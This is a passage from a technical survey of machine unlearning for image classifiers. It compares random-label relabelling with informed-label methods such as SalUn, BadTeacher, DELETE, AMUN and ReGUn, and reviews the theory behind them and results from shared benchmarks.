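Even so, the retrained model would probably not assign a probability of 1/9 to each remaining class. It has learned to recognise dogs and trucks, and it should give most cat images a higher probability of being dogs than trucks. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) uses the retrained model's predictions for the removed class to design an attack on class unlearning methods. A model can therefore have the correct forget accuracy of zero and still distribute its wrong answers across the other classes differently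 from the retrained model.

### How retained images change the end point

So far the cat image has been on its own. In random-sample forgetting, the retain set contains many other cats with their true label. Suppose the model cannot tell the two groups apart and gives every cat the same prediction, and let $\rho$ be the relabelled cats' share of the total training weight on cats. The average target is then

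$$p_{\text{cat}} = 1-\rho, \qquad p_k = \frac{\rho}{9} \ \text{ for every other class}$$

If the forget set is a tenth of the data and every example counts once, $\rho$ is 0.1 and the model settles at a probability of 0.9 for cat, so it still classifies every cat correctly. Cat stops being the most probable class only when $\rho$ exceeds 0.9, where the relabelled cats outweigh the others by more than nine to one. Habbati and colleagues write the random-label loss with separate averages for the forget set and the retain set. If the two averages had equal weight and cats were equally common in both sets, $\rho$ would be 0.5 and the model would still predict cat.

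The model therefore has to distinguish the forgotten cats from the others in order to misclassify only the forgotten ones. A large network can do this because it has enough weights to memorise individual images. But a model that responds differently to an image because it was in the forget set has not forgotten it. This memorisation explains the Boeing example of Chundawat and colleagues, and it occurs with any relabelling method that finetunes for too long.

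In class forgetting, the retain set contains no cats, so $\rho$ is 1 and no retained example directly contradicts the new labels. The model can learn one rule for all cats. The retain data then only protect the other classes, especially similar ones such as dogs.

These two cases show why the settings matter for random samples. The learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the model moves towards the new target, and the retain data change where it would end up. In the free-score example, a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1 would leave cat at 0.98 after 40 steps towards "truck". Fan and colleagues searched a hundredfold range of learning rates for SalUn. An owner who stops training at the right moment can match the retrained model's average accuracy with almost any of these labels.

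However, the match holds only on average. Stopping early lowers the model's confidence by about the same amount on every image, while a retrained model would lose confidence on some images and hardly any on others. For random samples, a better target would keep most of the probability on the true class when similar images remain in the retain set. A partly trained teacher comes closer to this, and several later methods choose their labels with the same aim.

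### The argument that random labels over-forget

Yu and colleagues turn this weakness into a formal proposition. They define over-forgetting separately for each image $x$ with true class $c$. It occurs when

$$p_{\theta_u}(c\mid x) < p_{\theta_*}(c\mid x) - \tau$$

where $\theta_u$ are the unlearned weights, $\theta_*$ the retrained ones, and $\tau$ a small tolerance. (One version of the inequality in their paper has the unlearned model on both sides, a misprint that the appendix corrects.) The proposition is that a method with access only to the forget set is prone to severe over-forgetting.

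The proof uses random labelling as its example. The gradient on the true class's score is $p_c$, the probability the model assigns to that class, so gradient descent keeps lowering $p_c$ as long as it is above zero. A retrained model would still recognise the image to some degree, because it has learned about the class from the retain set. The forget loss can't be used to detect when the model has reached that level, so the process has no proper stopping condition.

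The argument is sound for random samples, but it depends on some assumptions:

- Finetuning uses no retain data.
- It continues long enough for $p_c$ to pass the retrained model's value.
- The retain set still contains examples of the class. If it doesn't, the retrained model's probability is also near zero, and driving $p_c$ down is correct.

Yu and colleagues extend the conclusion to other gradient-based methods because these differ mainly in how they compute the gradient. But the methods also differ in where they stop. Gradient ascent has no minimum, whereas the problem with relabelling is mostly that it stops in the wrong place. In a ten-class model, a uniform soft label trains the model to give cat a probability of 0.1, which is far below what a retrained model would usually give.

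Retain data reduce the problem but don't remove it. Yu and colleagues used SalUn to make a model forget a random fifth of CIFAR-100. They found that the model consistently gave the true classes of the forgotten images lower probabilities than the retrained model did.

They also tested *long-tailed* forget sets, which take many images from a few classes and few from the rest, as might happen when one customer with narrow interests asks for erasure. On these sets, SalUn tended to forget too little of the heavily affected classes and too much of the lightly affected ones. This would be expected, because SalUn draws the wrong labels in the same way for every class, whereas a retrained model can hardly recognise a class that has lost nearly all its images but still recognises one that has lost only a few.

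FaLW, their own method, supplies a stopping rule and keeps the random labels. It compares the model's current probability $p$ for a forgotten image with its probabilities for unseen images of the same class, which have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $s_c$. It then multiplies the image's forget loss by

$$v = 1 + \mathrm{sign}(z)\,\big(\tanh|z|\big)^{1/b}, \qquad z = \frac{p-\mu_c}{s_c}$$

The exponent makes the weight change more sharply for classes with few images in the forget set. With $b=1$, a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.10, an image with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of about 1.72, which speeds up forgetting. If its probability drops to 0.80, the weight falls to 0.24 and forgetting nearly stops.

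When Yu and colleagues removed a balanced 30% of CIFAR-100, the average gap to retraining was 0.68 points for FaLW and 1.55 for SalUn. In the most skewed test, the gaps were 1.30 and 2.29. FaLW needs held-out images from every affected class, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. It also measures $\mu_c$ on the model it is changing, so if finetuning damages the model's predictions for cats in general, the standard of comparison falls too.

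### The argument that random labels loosen the original model

A more favourable theory comes from Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*. They ask when gradient updates can move a trained model away from its original weights at all. Near those weights, they approximate each example's loss by a quadratic bowl whose shape is given by its *Hessian* $H_i$, the matrix of second derivatives. If $u_k$ is the distance from the original weights after $k$ steps, their unlearning update is

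$$u_{k+1} = u_k - \frac{\eta}{B}\Big[(1-\alpha)\sum_{i\in \text{retain batch}} H_i u_k \;-\; \alpha\sum_{i\in \text{forget batch}} H_i u_k\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $B$ the batch size, and $\alpha$ the weight on forgetting. The update descends on the retain loss and ascends on the forget loss. Unlearning fails if the model's distance from its starting point shrinks to zero, and Chang and Khanna count the model as having escaped if that distance grows without limit.

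The outcome depends on *coherence*, $\sigma$, which measures how far the examples' bowls curve in the same directions. When the retain and forget sets are highly coherent, the two sums largely cancel and the model stays put. Chang and Khanna prove that it escapes if

$$\lambda_{\max}(D) \;\ge\; \frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma}{\eta\Big[(1-\alpha)\,n_f\sqrt{\tfrac{n_r}{B}-1}+\alpha\, n_r\sqrt{\tfrac{n_f}{B}-1}\Big]}$$

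where $D$ is a weighted average of the two sets' Hessians, $\lambda_{\max}$ its steepest curvature, and $n_r$ and $n_f$ the sizes of the sets. Lower coherence reduces the right-hand side and makes escape easier. They argue that random labels have this effect. With random labels, in their view, the gradients of forgotten images become almost uncorrelated with one another and with the retain set, so the retain data no longer hold the model in place.

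This is an interpretation of the theorem, which covers gradient ascent, not relabelling. The proof assumes that the loss is quadratic near the original weights and that every example's gradient is zero there. The second assumption is reasonable for images with their true labels, but it fails when the labels change. In the cat example, relabelling changes the gradient on the cat score from −0.01 to 0.99. That gradient moves the model away from its original weights on the first step, whatever the coherence.

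Random wrong labels also have more similar effects than the argument implies. Training on any of them lowers the cat score by the same amount, and only the class whose score rises varies. For two such cat images labelled "truck" and "ship", the gradients on the scores have a correlation (cosine similarity) of about 0.49 rather than zero. The argument is more plausible for a forget set drawn from all classes, where relabelling lowers a different score for each class.

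The theory also defines coherence through curvature, which depends on the labels only in part. The gradient on a score is $p_i - t_i$, and differentiating it again removes the target. In terms of the weights, the Hessian is

$$H = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J + \sum_k (p_k-t_k)\,\nabla^2_\theta z_k$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. New labels change only the second term. They might reduce coherence through it, but Chang and Khanna did not test this.

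Their experiments used gradient ascent on the forget set. In simulations with artificial Hessians, the boundary between returning and escaping closely matched the theory. They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, to make it memorise more. After 450 unlearning steps, the average forget loss was 5.58 with the most noise and 2.50 with the least, though results varied widely between runs. This supports their broader claim that memorised images are easier to forget, but it doesn't show that random labels help for the reason they give. A model can also escape from the original model without reaching the retrained one.

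### The methods side by side

The table describes the standard version of each method for classifiers. All three also need a choice of learning rate and number of epochs.

| Method | Target for a forgotten image | Weights changed | Data needed | Other tuning choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesiac | Random wrong hard label; several for selected examples | All | Forget set and whole retain set, with true labels | Number of copies |
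| BadTeacher | Near-uniform output of an untrained network | All | Forget set and part of the retain set (30% in the main tests); no class labels | Type of incompetent teacher, share of the retain set |
| SalUn | Random wrong hard label | Those with the largest gradients, half by default | Forget set and retain set, with true labels | Sparsity, weight on the retain loss |

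## Choosing the new label from what the model already predicts

A model trained to recognise cats usually gives a picture of a cat a higher probability of being a dog than a ship. Random labelling doesn't use this information, but several later methods use these probabilities, or the model's behaviour on unseen images, to choose a target closer to what a retrained model would predict.

We can compare them using the three-class model from the first section, which gives a cat picture in the forget set probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for ship.

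### The nearest wrong class

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Boundary Unlearning*, wanted to remove whole classes. They looked at how a retrained model classifies images of the class it never saw, and found that it assigns most of them to a few particular classes. Their method Boundary Shrink therefore gives each image the label of the nearest wrong class:

1. Compute how each pixel of the picture affects the original model's loss.
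2. Change every pixel by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss: $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x H(y,p_{\theta_o}(x))\big)$.
3. Run the altered picture through the original model and take its top class as the new label.
4. Finetune the original model on the unaltered picture with this label, using no retain data.

The model probably classifies the altered cat picture $x'$ as a dog, so the new label is "dog". But a single step of fixed size may not change the predicted class. If the model still predicts cat for $x'$, the picture keeps its old label. Chen and colleagues use a fairly large $\epsilon$, which makes this less likely.

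In their test on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, Boundary Shrink left 5.94% accuracy on the removed class, compared with 10.40% for random labels and 0% for the retrained model. Test accuracy on the other nine classes was 83.13%, compared with 81.81% for random labels and 85.74% for the retrained model. The 10.40% again suggests that the random draw could include the true label. If so, part of the improvement over random labels is not due to nearness.

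*Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared Boundary Shrink with random labels on ResNet-18. Both reduced forget accuracy to below 0.3%. Test accuracy on the other classes was 84.56% with Boundary Shrink and 82.18% with random labels, compared with 95.20% for the retrained model. Using the nearest label therefore recovered only about two of the thirteen points that random labels had lost.

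A simpler version of the rule appeared in 2025 for *quantised* networks, which store each weight in very few bits so that they can run on phones and similar devices. A four-bit weight has only 16 possible values. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Machine Unlearning for Quantized Neural Networks via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting*, argue that such networks are especially sensitive to the noise from random labels. They designed their method mainly for random-sample forgetting. Their "Similar Labels" rule alters no pictures and chooses the wrong class whose probability is closest to that of the true class $y$:

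$$\tilde y = \arg\min_{k\neq y}\,|p_k - p_y|$$

For the cat, the difference is 0.82 for dog and 0.88 for ship, so the label is "dog". The method chooses again at the start of every epoch, using the current model, and it picks the most similar class only while the true class is still the most probable one. Suppose that after some finetuning the model gives 0.11 for cat, 0.80 for dog and 0.09 for ship. Ship's probability is now the closest to cat's, so the label switches to "ship".

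Tong and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the rule, that when two classes have similar probabilities, their labels give the model nearly the same gradient. This is wrong too, at least for the gradients on the scores. In the example, the gradient is (−0.10, 0.08, 0.02) under "cat" and (0.90, −0.92, 0.02) under "dog". These point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.98, compared with −0.60 between "cat" and "ship". The gradients would still conflict if cat and dog were equally probable, because each label raises its own class's score and lowers the other's. A better reason to prefer "dog" is that the model has to change less, since the loss starts at 2.5 for "dog" and 3.9 for "ship".

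The method's results are more convincing than the argument for it. When Tong and colleagues removed a random tenth of CIFAR-100 from a four-bit ResNet-18, their method's average gap to the retrained model was 3.11 points, compared with 6.05 for SalUn and 9.89 for random labels. The method also balances the two losses by giving less weight to the one with larger gradients. The gap was 4.10 without Similar Labels and 4.57 without the balancing, so either change alone accounts for most of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, the full method and SalUn were practically tied, at 1.30 and 1.31.

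### Putting the wrong label on an altered picture

AMUN, short for "adversarial machine unlearning", also uses the nearest wrong class but attaches it to a different picture. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *AMUN*, designed it for random-sample forgetting. It relies on *adversarial examples*, pictures with small changes that make a model misclassify them. For each image in the forget set, the program proceeds as follows:

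1. Set a small limit on how far the picture may change.
2. Search within that limit for a version that the original model misclassifies, using 50 small gradient steps.
3. If the model still predicts the true class, double the limit and search again.
4. Store the altered picture with the wrong class that the model predicts for it.

The program then finetunes on the altered pictures, the retain set and, surprisingly, the forget set with its true labels. The cat stays in the training data as "cat", next to an almost identical picture labelled "dog". If the model gave both the same prediction, the loss would be lowest at half cat and half dog. A network can tell them apart, so its confidence in the original picture falls by less than that. A retrained model is also less confident about images it has not seen, and this is the behaviour that AMUN tries to reproduce. (For very large forget sets,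 Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues got better results by leaving out the unaltered forget images.)

The altered picture produces a smaller update because the model already predicts the new label for it. Suppose the model predicts 0.52 for dog and 0.46 for cat on the altered picture of a cat. The gradient on the dog score is then −0.48, about half the −0.92 that the same label would produce on the original picture.

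These are the average gaps to retraining for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They include results from a newer and stronger membership inference attack than the one in the SalUn paper, so they aren't comparable with the gaps reported there.

| Removed | Retain data used | Random labels | SalUn | AMUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 1.74 | 1.44 | 0.62 |
| 50% | Yes | 1.38 | 1.36 | 0.33 |
| 10% | No | 4.31 | 4.11 | 1.94 |
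| 50% | No | 4.29 | 4.40 | 2.51 |

Without retain data, random labels and SalUn both left forget accuracy at 100%, so they hardly changed the model. The learning rate search presumably settled on a very low rate because stronger finetuning did too much damage elsewhere. AMUN, also without retain data, reached 94.28% after removing a tenth of the data, close to the retrained model's 94.49%.

AMUN's success depends on both the altered pictures and the labels it gives them. Test accuracy fell much further when Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues put the same wrong labels on the unaltered pictures, which is essentially Boundary Shrink. It also fell when they kept the altered pictures but gave them other wrong labels. In the 10% test with retain data, Boundary Shrink had an average gap of 3.48 points, twice that of random labels. "Dog" is a reasonable label for a cat when the owner wants to remove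 all cats, but when the cat is chosen at random, the retrained model would usually still predict "cat".

*AMUN* also gives a bound on the distance to the retrained weights $\theta_*$ after a single gradient step from the original weights $\theta_o$ to the unlearned weights $\theta_u$. For one picture $x$ with label $y$, and an altered version $x'$ at distance $\delta$ with the wrong label $y'$,

$$\|\theta_u-\theta_*\|^2 \le \|\theta_o-\theta_*\|^2 + 2\eta\,(L\delta - C)$$

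$$C = \ell_o(x',y) + \ell_u(x',y') - \ell_*(x,y) - \ell_*(x',y')$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the upper limit on how fast the loss can change as the picture changes, and $\ell_o$, $\ell_u$ and $\ell_*$ are the losses of the original, unlearned and retrained models. The step is guaranteed to bring the model closer to the retrained one only if $C$ exceeds $L\delta$.

This condition is hard to meet. The proof assumes the original model has no loss on $x$, so $\ell_o(x',y)$ is at most $L\delta$. The retrained model must therefore have a smaller total loss on the two pictures than the unlearned model has on the altered one alone. That is plausible only if the retrained model also misclassifies the altered picture, which an owner can't check without retraining. The proof also requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. The bound is best read as a reason to keep the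 alterations small, and the experiments are much better evidence that the method works.

### Removing the class and keeping the proportions

Zhou and colleagues returned to class forgetting and allowed themselves only the forget set. Their method, DELETE, uses the original model's output as a soft label after removing the forgotten class:

1. Run the image through a frozen copy of the original model.
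2. Set the probability of the forgotten class to zero.
3. Divide the other probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one.
4. Finetune the model towards the result.

For the cat image, the probabilities of dog and ship rise from 0.08 and 0.02 to 0.80 and 0.20, so dog remains four times as likely as ship.

The method comes from splitting the loss into two parts. Let $c$ be the forgotten class, $t$ the target and $p$ the model's prediction. Let $\hat t$ and $\hat p$ be the target and prediction for the remaining classes, rescaled to add up to one. For each remaining class, $t_k = (1-t_c)\,\hat t_k$ and $p_k = (1-p_c)\,\hat p_k$. Putting these into the KL divergence gives

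$$\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,p) = \underbrace{t_c\log\frac{t_c}{p_c} + (1-t_c)\log\frac{1-t_c}{1-p_c}}_{\text{forgetting loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{(1-t_c)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat t\,\|\,\hat p)}_{\text{retention loss}}$$

The forgetting loss depends only on the forgotten class's probability, and the retention loss depends only on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. When $t_c$ is zero, the total loss simplifies to $-\log(1-p_c) + \mathrm{KL}(\hat t\,\|\,\hat p)$.

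Zhou and colleagues argue that random relabelling is a special case, in which $\hat t$ puts all its probability on one wrong class. For the cat, the forgetting loss starts at 2.30 whichever wrong class is used as the label. The retention loss starts at 1.61 for "ship", 0.22 for "dog" and zero for DELETE, whose target keeps the model's relative probabilities for all classes except cat. They conclude that relabelling lacks supervision for classes other than the old and new labels, because the terms for those classes drop out of the loss.

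The first step of the argument holds if the draw excludes the true label. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) describes random labelling for class forgetting as drawing labels only from the retained classes. If the draw can include the true label, $t_c$ is above zero on average and the forgetting loss has a different minimum.

The second step isn't quite right, because a hard label also supervises the classes whose terms drop out of the loss. The softmax ties all the probabilities together. With the label "ship", the gradient on the dog score is 0.08, so training lowers that score and pushes the dog probability towards zero. Random labels therefore give the remaining classes poor guidance rather than none. On average they favour every wrong class equally, which erases the model's information that cats look more like dogs than like ships.

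The decomposition also covers only the loss on the forget set. Amnesiac and SalUn normally train on the retain set as well, where the true labels supervise the remaining classes directly. The results of Zhou and colleagues for one CIFAR-10 class and ResNet-18 show how much this matters:

| Method | Retain data used | Test accuracy, removed class | Test accuracy, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | Yes | 0% | 95.20% |
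| Random labels | No | 1.60% | 82.18% |
| SalUn | No | 10.50% | 70.18% |
| SalUn | Yes | 0.10% | 93.91% |
| BadTeacher | No | 18.80% | 87.13% |
| BadTeacher | Yes | 0.30% | 94.98% |
| DELETE | No | 0% | 95.03% |

DELETE came within 0.17 points of the retrained model without any retain data. BadTeacher nearly matched it when it could use retain data, and did slightly better on CIFAR-100, with 77.63% accuracy on the remaining classes against DELETE's 76.57%. The argument against random labels is therefore strongest when the owner no longer has the retain set. Without retain data, after 20 classes were removed from CIFAR-100, DELETE kept 79.30% accuracy on the remaining classes, compared with 59.35% for random labels.

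Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the proportions matter by raising the temperature to flatten them. Accuracy on the other CIFAR-10 classes fell to 76.92% at a temperature of 5 and 18.81% at 15. This supports their explanation, but something else must have contributed to the collapse, because accuracy was still 82.18% with random labels, which are just as flat on average. Random labels may have done better because their learning rate was more suitable.

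### Correcting the proportions

DELETE assumes that without cats in the training data, the model would divide the cat probability among the other classes in proportion to the probabilities it already gives them. Retrained models tend to favour one class more strongly than this. A model retrained without cars classifies most cars as trucks, more than would be expected from the original model's leftover probabilities.

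The method TRW, or "tilted reweighting", corrects for this. The name comes from the thesis by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*. The fuller account is in Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, a later version of the paper on output reweighting mentioned in the previous section, which spells the name TREW. The rule is for class forgetting and starts with DELETE's target $\hat p_k$, calculated from the original model:

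1. Measure the similarity $s_k$ between each remaining class and the forgotten one, by comparing the weights that the last layer uses for the two classes.
2. Multiply each $\hat p_k$ by $e^{\beta s_k}$, which favours similar classes.
3. Divide by the sum:

$$q_k = \frac{\hat p_k\,e^{\beta s_k}}{\sum_{j\neq c}\hat p_j\,e^{\beta s_j}}, \qquad q_c = 0$$

With $\beta=0$, this is DELETE's target. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues use $\beta=10$ in all their main comparisons. If dog's similarity to cat is 0.1 and ship's is −0.1, this value raises the ratio of dog to ship from 4 to about 30, so the target becomes 0.97 for dog and 0.03 for ship.

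They prove that, among all targets with the same average similarity to the forgotten class, this one is closest to the original model's output. They also prove that any positive $\beta$ up to the best value, and somewhat beyond it, gives a target at least as close to the retrained model's prediction as $\beta=0$ does. The best value is unknown without retraining. In their proof, they assume it is positive because that is what they saw in the retrained models they examined.

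When they removed one CIFAR-10 class from ResNet-18, accuracy on the remaining classes was 94.28% with TRW, 92.11% with SalUn and 84.74% with random labels, compared with 94.83% for the retrained model. Accuracy on the removed class was zero for all four. The average gap from the retrained model was 0.59 points for TRW, 15.29 for random labels and 23.01 for SalUn. However, most of the two larger gaps comes from an attack that the researchers themselves designed to detect wrongly distributed probabilities. They also average signed differences, so a score above the retrained model's cancels one below it. With absolute differences, TRW's gap is still small, at 0.86 points.

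This main comparison leaves out DELETE, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement comes from the tilt. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues do report that positive values of $\beta$ help as long as they aren't extreme. They also found that measuring similarity separately for each image matched the retrained model less well than using one value per class.

### Learning from held-out images

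For random-sample forgetting, a retrained model should treat the forgotten images like any other images it hasn't seen. Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, turn this into a target. Their method, ReGUn, uses *held-out* images, which come from the same source as the training data but which the model never trained on. It makes a new target for every batch:

1. Take a batch of forget images and count how many belong to each class.
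2. Draw the same number of held-out images from each class.
3. Run these through a frozen copy of the original model and average the outputs.
4. Use that average as the soft label for every forget image in the batch.

The program finetunes towards this target while training on retain images with their true labels.

If the batch contains only cats, the target is the original model's average prediction for unseen cats, such as 0.80 for cat, 0.15 for dog and 0.05 for ship. This is an excellent label for a randomly chosen cat. But a random forget set produces mixed batches. Suppose the batch has one cat, one dog and one ship, and the model's outputs for the three held-out images are (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), (0.20, 0.75, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.90). The average is (0.35, 0.32, 0.33), which becomes the label for the cat, the dog and the ship.

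For random-sample forgetting on CIFAR-10, the target used by Mirlach and colleagues is nearly uniform, although they stress that it is not uniform in general. In a random batch of 128 images, about 13 belong to each class, so a cat's target gives cat a probability of around 0.11. This target is very close to the one BadTeacher uses. Their tests are consistent with this. Producing the targets with a retrained model instead of the original made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, with average gaps of 1.99 and 2.02 points when a tenth of the data was to be forgotten. Using far fewer held-out images also made little difference. Averaging each class separately would preserve the information that is lost when a batch mixes classes. So would giving each image its own target, such as the output of a teacher trained on neighbouring data.

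ReGUn still did well in comparison with other methods. These are average gaps to retraining, with Swin-T, a type of vision transformer, as the second network:

| Network and dataset | Removed | SalUn | BadTeacher | AMUN | ReGUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 1.64 | 1.94 | 3.94 | 1.21 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 2.48 | 2.39 | 1.46 | 2.00 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 2.00 | 2.37 | 1.84 | 1.48 |
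| Swin-T, Tiny ImageNet | 1% | 3.73 | 6.83 | 6.55 | 5.82 |
| Swin-T, Tiny ImageNet | 10% | 7.03 | 6.99 | 5.93 | 3.05 |
| Swin-T, Tiny ImageNet | 50% | 5.36 | 6.72 | 5.34 | 1.37 |

On Tiny ImageNet, ReGUn was clearly the closest to retraining in two of the three tests. Its targets, like BadTeacher's, are spread over many classes, so part of its advantage over BadTeacher may come from how it treats the retain set and how it weights the two losses.

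The method is poorly suited to class forgetting. If every forget image is a cat, the original model's predictions for held-out cats produce a target that strongly favours "cat", a label that a retrained model would never predict. Mirlach and colleagues found that a retrained model gives better targets in this case, but unlearning would be unnecessary if the owner already had one.

### What the informed labels cost

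Each of these methods needs something that random labels do not:

| Method | Extra computation | Extra data | Assumption about the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Shrink | One altered picture per forget image | None | It chooses the nearest wrong class |
| Similar Labels | Predictions for the forget set in every epoch | None | It tends towards the class with the closest probability |
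| AMUN | At least 50 gradient steps per forget image | None | The altered pictures fool it too |
| DELETE | The original model's output for each forget image | None | It keeps the proportions between the other classes |
| TRW | As DELETE, plus the class similarities | None | It favours similar classes, by an amount that the owner must guess |
| ReGUn | The original model's output for held-out images | Held-out images | It treats forgotten images like other unseen ones |

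The search for labels can take up much of the time that unlearning is supposed to save. On CIFAR-10, Boundary Shrink was 4.8 times faster than retraining. Boundary Expanding, the extra-class method from the same paper, needs no search and was 29.7 times faster than retraining. AMUN's search takes even longer than Boundary Shrink's. A one-step search is faster, but it finds altered pictures further from the originals, and the results are worse.

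DELETE adds very little computation and doesn't need the retain set, so it is the least demanding choice for removing a class. ReGUn also adds little computation, but it needs images that were kept out of training or new ones of the same kind. Mirlach and colleagues set aside about 4,500 images for CIFAR-10, although a small fraction of these gave similar results.

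## Forgetting and retained accuracy in shared tests

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced a method and chose its settings. Several groups have since compared the relabelling methods on the same models and forget sets.

### Nine kinds of data, no retrained model

In *MU-Bench*, Cheng and Amiri (2024) tested five methods on images, text, speech and video: random labels, BadTeacher, SalUn, gradient ascent and SCRUB. SCRUB trains the model's outputs to differ from the original model's on the forget set and match them elsewhere. The forget sets were random samples of 1% to 10% of the training data. Cheng and Amiri tried four learning rates and repeated every experiment five times.

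They concluded that random labels and SalUn were the most effective general methods, and that BadTeacher and SCRUB could bring accuracy on the forget set down to chance. The results for the separate tasks are much less uniform:

| Task | Random labels and SalUn | BadTeacher |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | Kept test accuracy but failed to forget | Near chance on the forget set, 40% on the other data |
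| Film reviews, positive or negative | Near chance on the forget set, little other damage | Failed to forget |
| Drug interactions in medical text | Forgot | Failed completely to forget |
| True or false statements about pairs of photographs | Forgot, SalUn almost to zero accuracy | Failed to forget |
| Spoken commands | Forgot very little | Lost too much test accuracy |
| Human actions in video | Over 90% forget accuracy left | Over 90% forget accuracy left |
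| Summaries and biographies | Little effect on any data | Lost knowledge of all the data |

In a test with an image generator, a classifier still recognised 48.2% of the forgotten images after SalUn, 64.6% after random labels and 69.1% after BadTeacher. Cheng and Amiri write that SalUn beat all the other methods by 5.1 points on average. That figure is the gap between SalUn's score and the mean of the other four methods. One of those four, gradient ascent, caused far more forgetting than SalUn, with only 3.7% of the images still recognised.

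BadTeacher could forget the least data before test accuracy fell. Cheng and Amiri attribute this partly to the computation it needs, because each step processes forget and retain examples together. With a fixed amount of computation, random labels and SalUn did better.

The words "forgot" and "failed" in the table may mislead, because the benchmark has no retrained model for comparison and treats lower forget accuracy as better. Cheng and Amiri defend this choice by arguing that retraining is expensive and sometimes impossible, and that a retrained model often still does well on the deleted data. The first point is fair, but the second describes ordinary generalisation, which unlearning need not remove. Chance accuracy on a random sample of film reviews is therefore probably over-forgetting, although the benchmark counts it as success. The video result may not be a failure, since a retrained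 model might also have scored over 90%.

SalUn's near-zero accuracy on the statements about photographs is the clearest case. There are only two possible answers, so a model that is almost always wrong has learned to give the opposite one. Cheng and Amiri themselves warn that such a low score could reveal which examples someone wanted removed. (Their published attack success rates and running times are the same five numbers for the same five methods, so at least one of the two lists must be a mistake.)

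### Eighteen methods and a large tuning budget

*Deep Unlearn* tested 18 methods on image classification only, using five datasets and two networks of about 11 million weights each, ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer. One dataset was used only with ResNet-18, so there were nine pairings of dataset and network. The forget set was always a random tenth of the training data. For each method, the researchers tried 300 combinations of settings to find the one that produced a model close to the retrained model in accuracy and resistant to a simple membership attack. They then ran the best settings on ten original models with different random starting weights.

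To rank the methods, they sorted them into best, middle and worst groups in each of the nine combinations. These are the numbers of times that some of them reached the best group:

| Method | Best group, accuracy | Best group, attack |
|---|---|---|
| Masked small gradients | 8 | 9 |
| Finetuning on the retain set | 8 | 6 |
| SalUn | 6 | 6 |
| Random labels | 5 | 6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain data | 5 | 5 |
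| BadTeacher | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 |

The winning method, masked small gradients, came from a 2023 unlearning competition. It resets the weights with the smallest gradients and then fine-tunes the model on the retain set.

Plain finetuning on the retain set was more accurate than any of the three relabelling methods. In Fan and colleagues' tests, finetuning had produced hardly any forgetting, so a wider search for settings seems to have made a large difference. A relabelling method needs to outperform tuned finetuning to show that its labels help.

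The accuracy ranking uses a score that adds up the relative differences from the retrained model:

$$\text{deviation} = \left|\frac{R_u}{R_r}-1\right| + \left|\frac{F_u}{F_r}-1\right| + \left|\frac{T_u}{T_r}-1\right|$$

Here $R$, $F$ and $T$ are retain, forget and test accuracy, and the subscripts stand for the unlearned and the retrained model. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the results were:

| Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Deviation | Speed relative to retraining |
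|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 55% | 100% | 55% | 0 | 1 |
| Original | 98% | 98% | 56% | 0.85 | – |
| Finetuning on the retain set | 55% | 98% | 54% | 0.05 | 5.2 times |
| Random labels | 55% | 100% | 52% | 0.06 | 3.7 times |
| SalUn | 49% | 98% | 51% | 0.18 | 10.7 times |
| BadTeacher | 68% | 98% | 54% | 0.27 | 9.4 times |
| Masked small gradients | 38% | 91% | 38% | 0.71 | 4.5 times |

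Random labels matched the retrained model's forget accuracy but lost three points of test accuracy. SalUn forgot somewhat too much. BadTeacher kept almost all of its test accuracy but left forget accuracy 13 points too high. The method ranked first overall lost 17 points of test accuracy on this dataset, so a high overall rank is weak evidence of how well a method will do on a particular dataset.

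*Deep Unlearn* calls random relabelling and gradient ascent inadequate as the only baselines for a new method, and recommends gradient ascent with retain data instead. Its results support this for plain gradient ascent but not for random relabelling. Gradient ascent with retain data reached the best accuracy group as often as random relabelling did, and the best attack group one time fewer. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, its deviation was 0.29, almost five times that of random relabelling.

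### How far the two benchmarks disagree

*Deep Unlearn* and *MU-Bench* have five methods in common. Among these, *Deep Unlearn* ranks SalUn first for accuracy, then random labels, SCRUB, BadTeacher and gradient ascent. *MU-Bench* also puts SalUn and random labels at the top. Much of the apparent conflict between the two rankings therefore comes from methods that only one benchmark tested, such as masked small gradients and plain finetuning, which are missing from *MU-Bench*.

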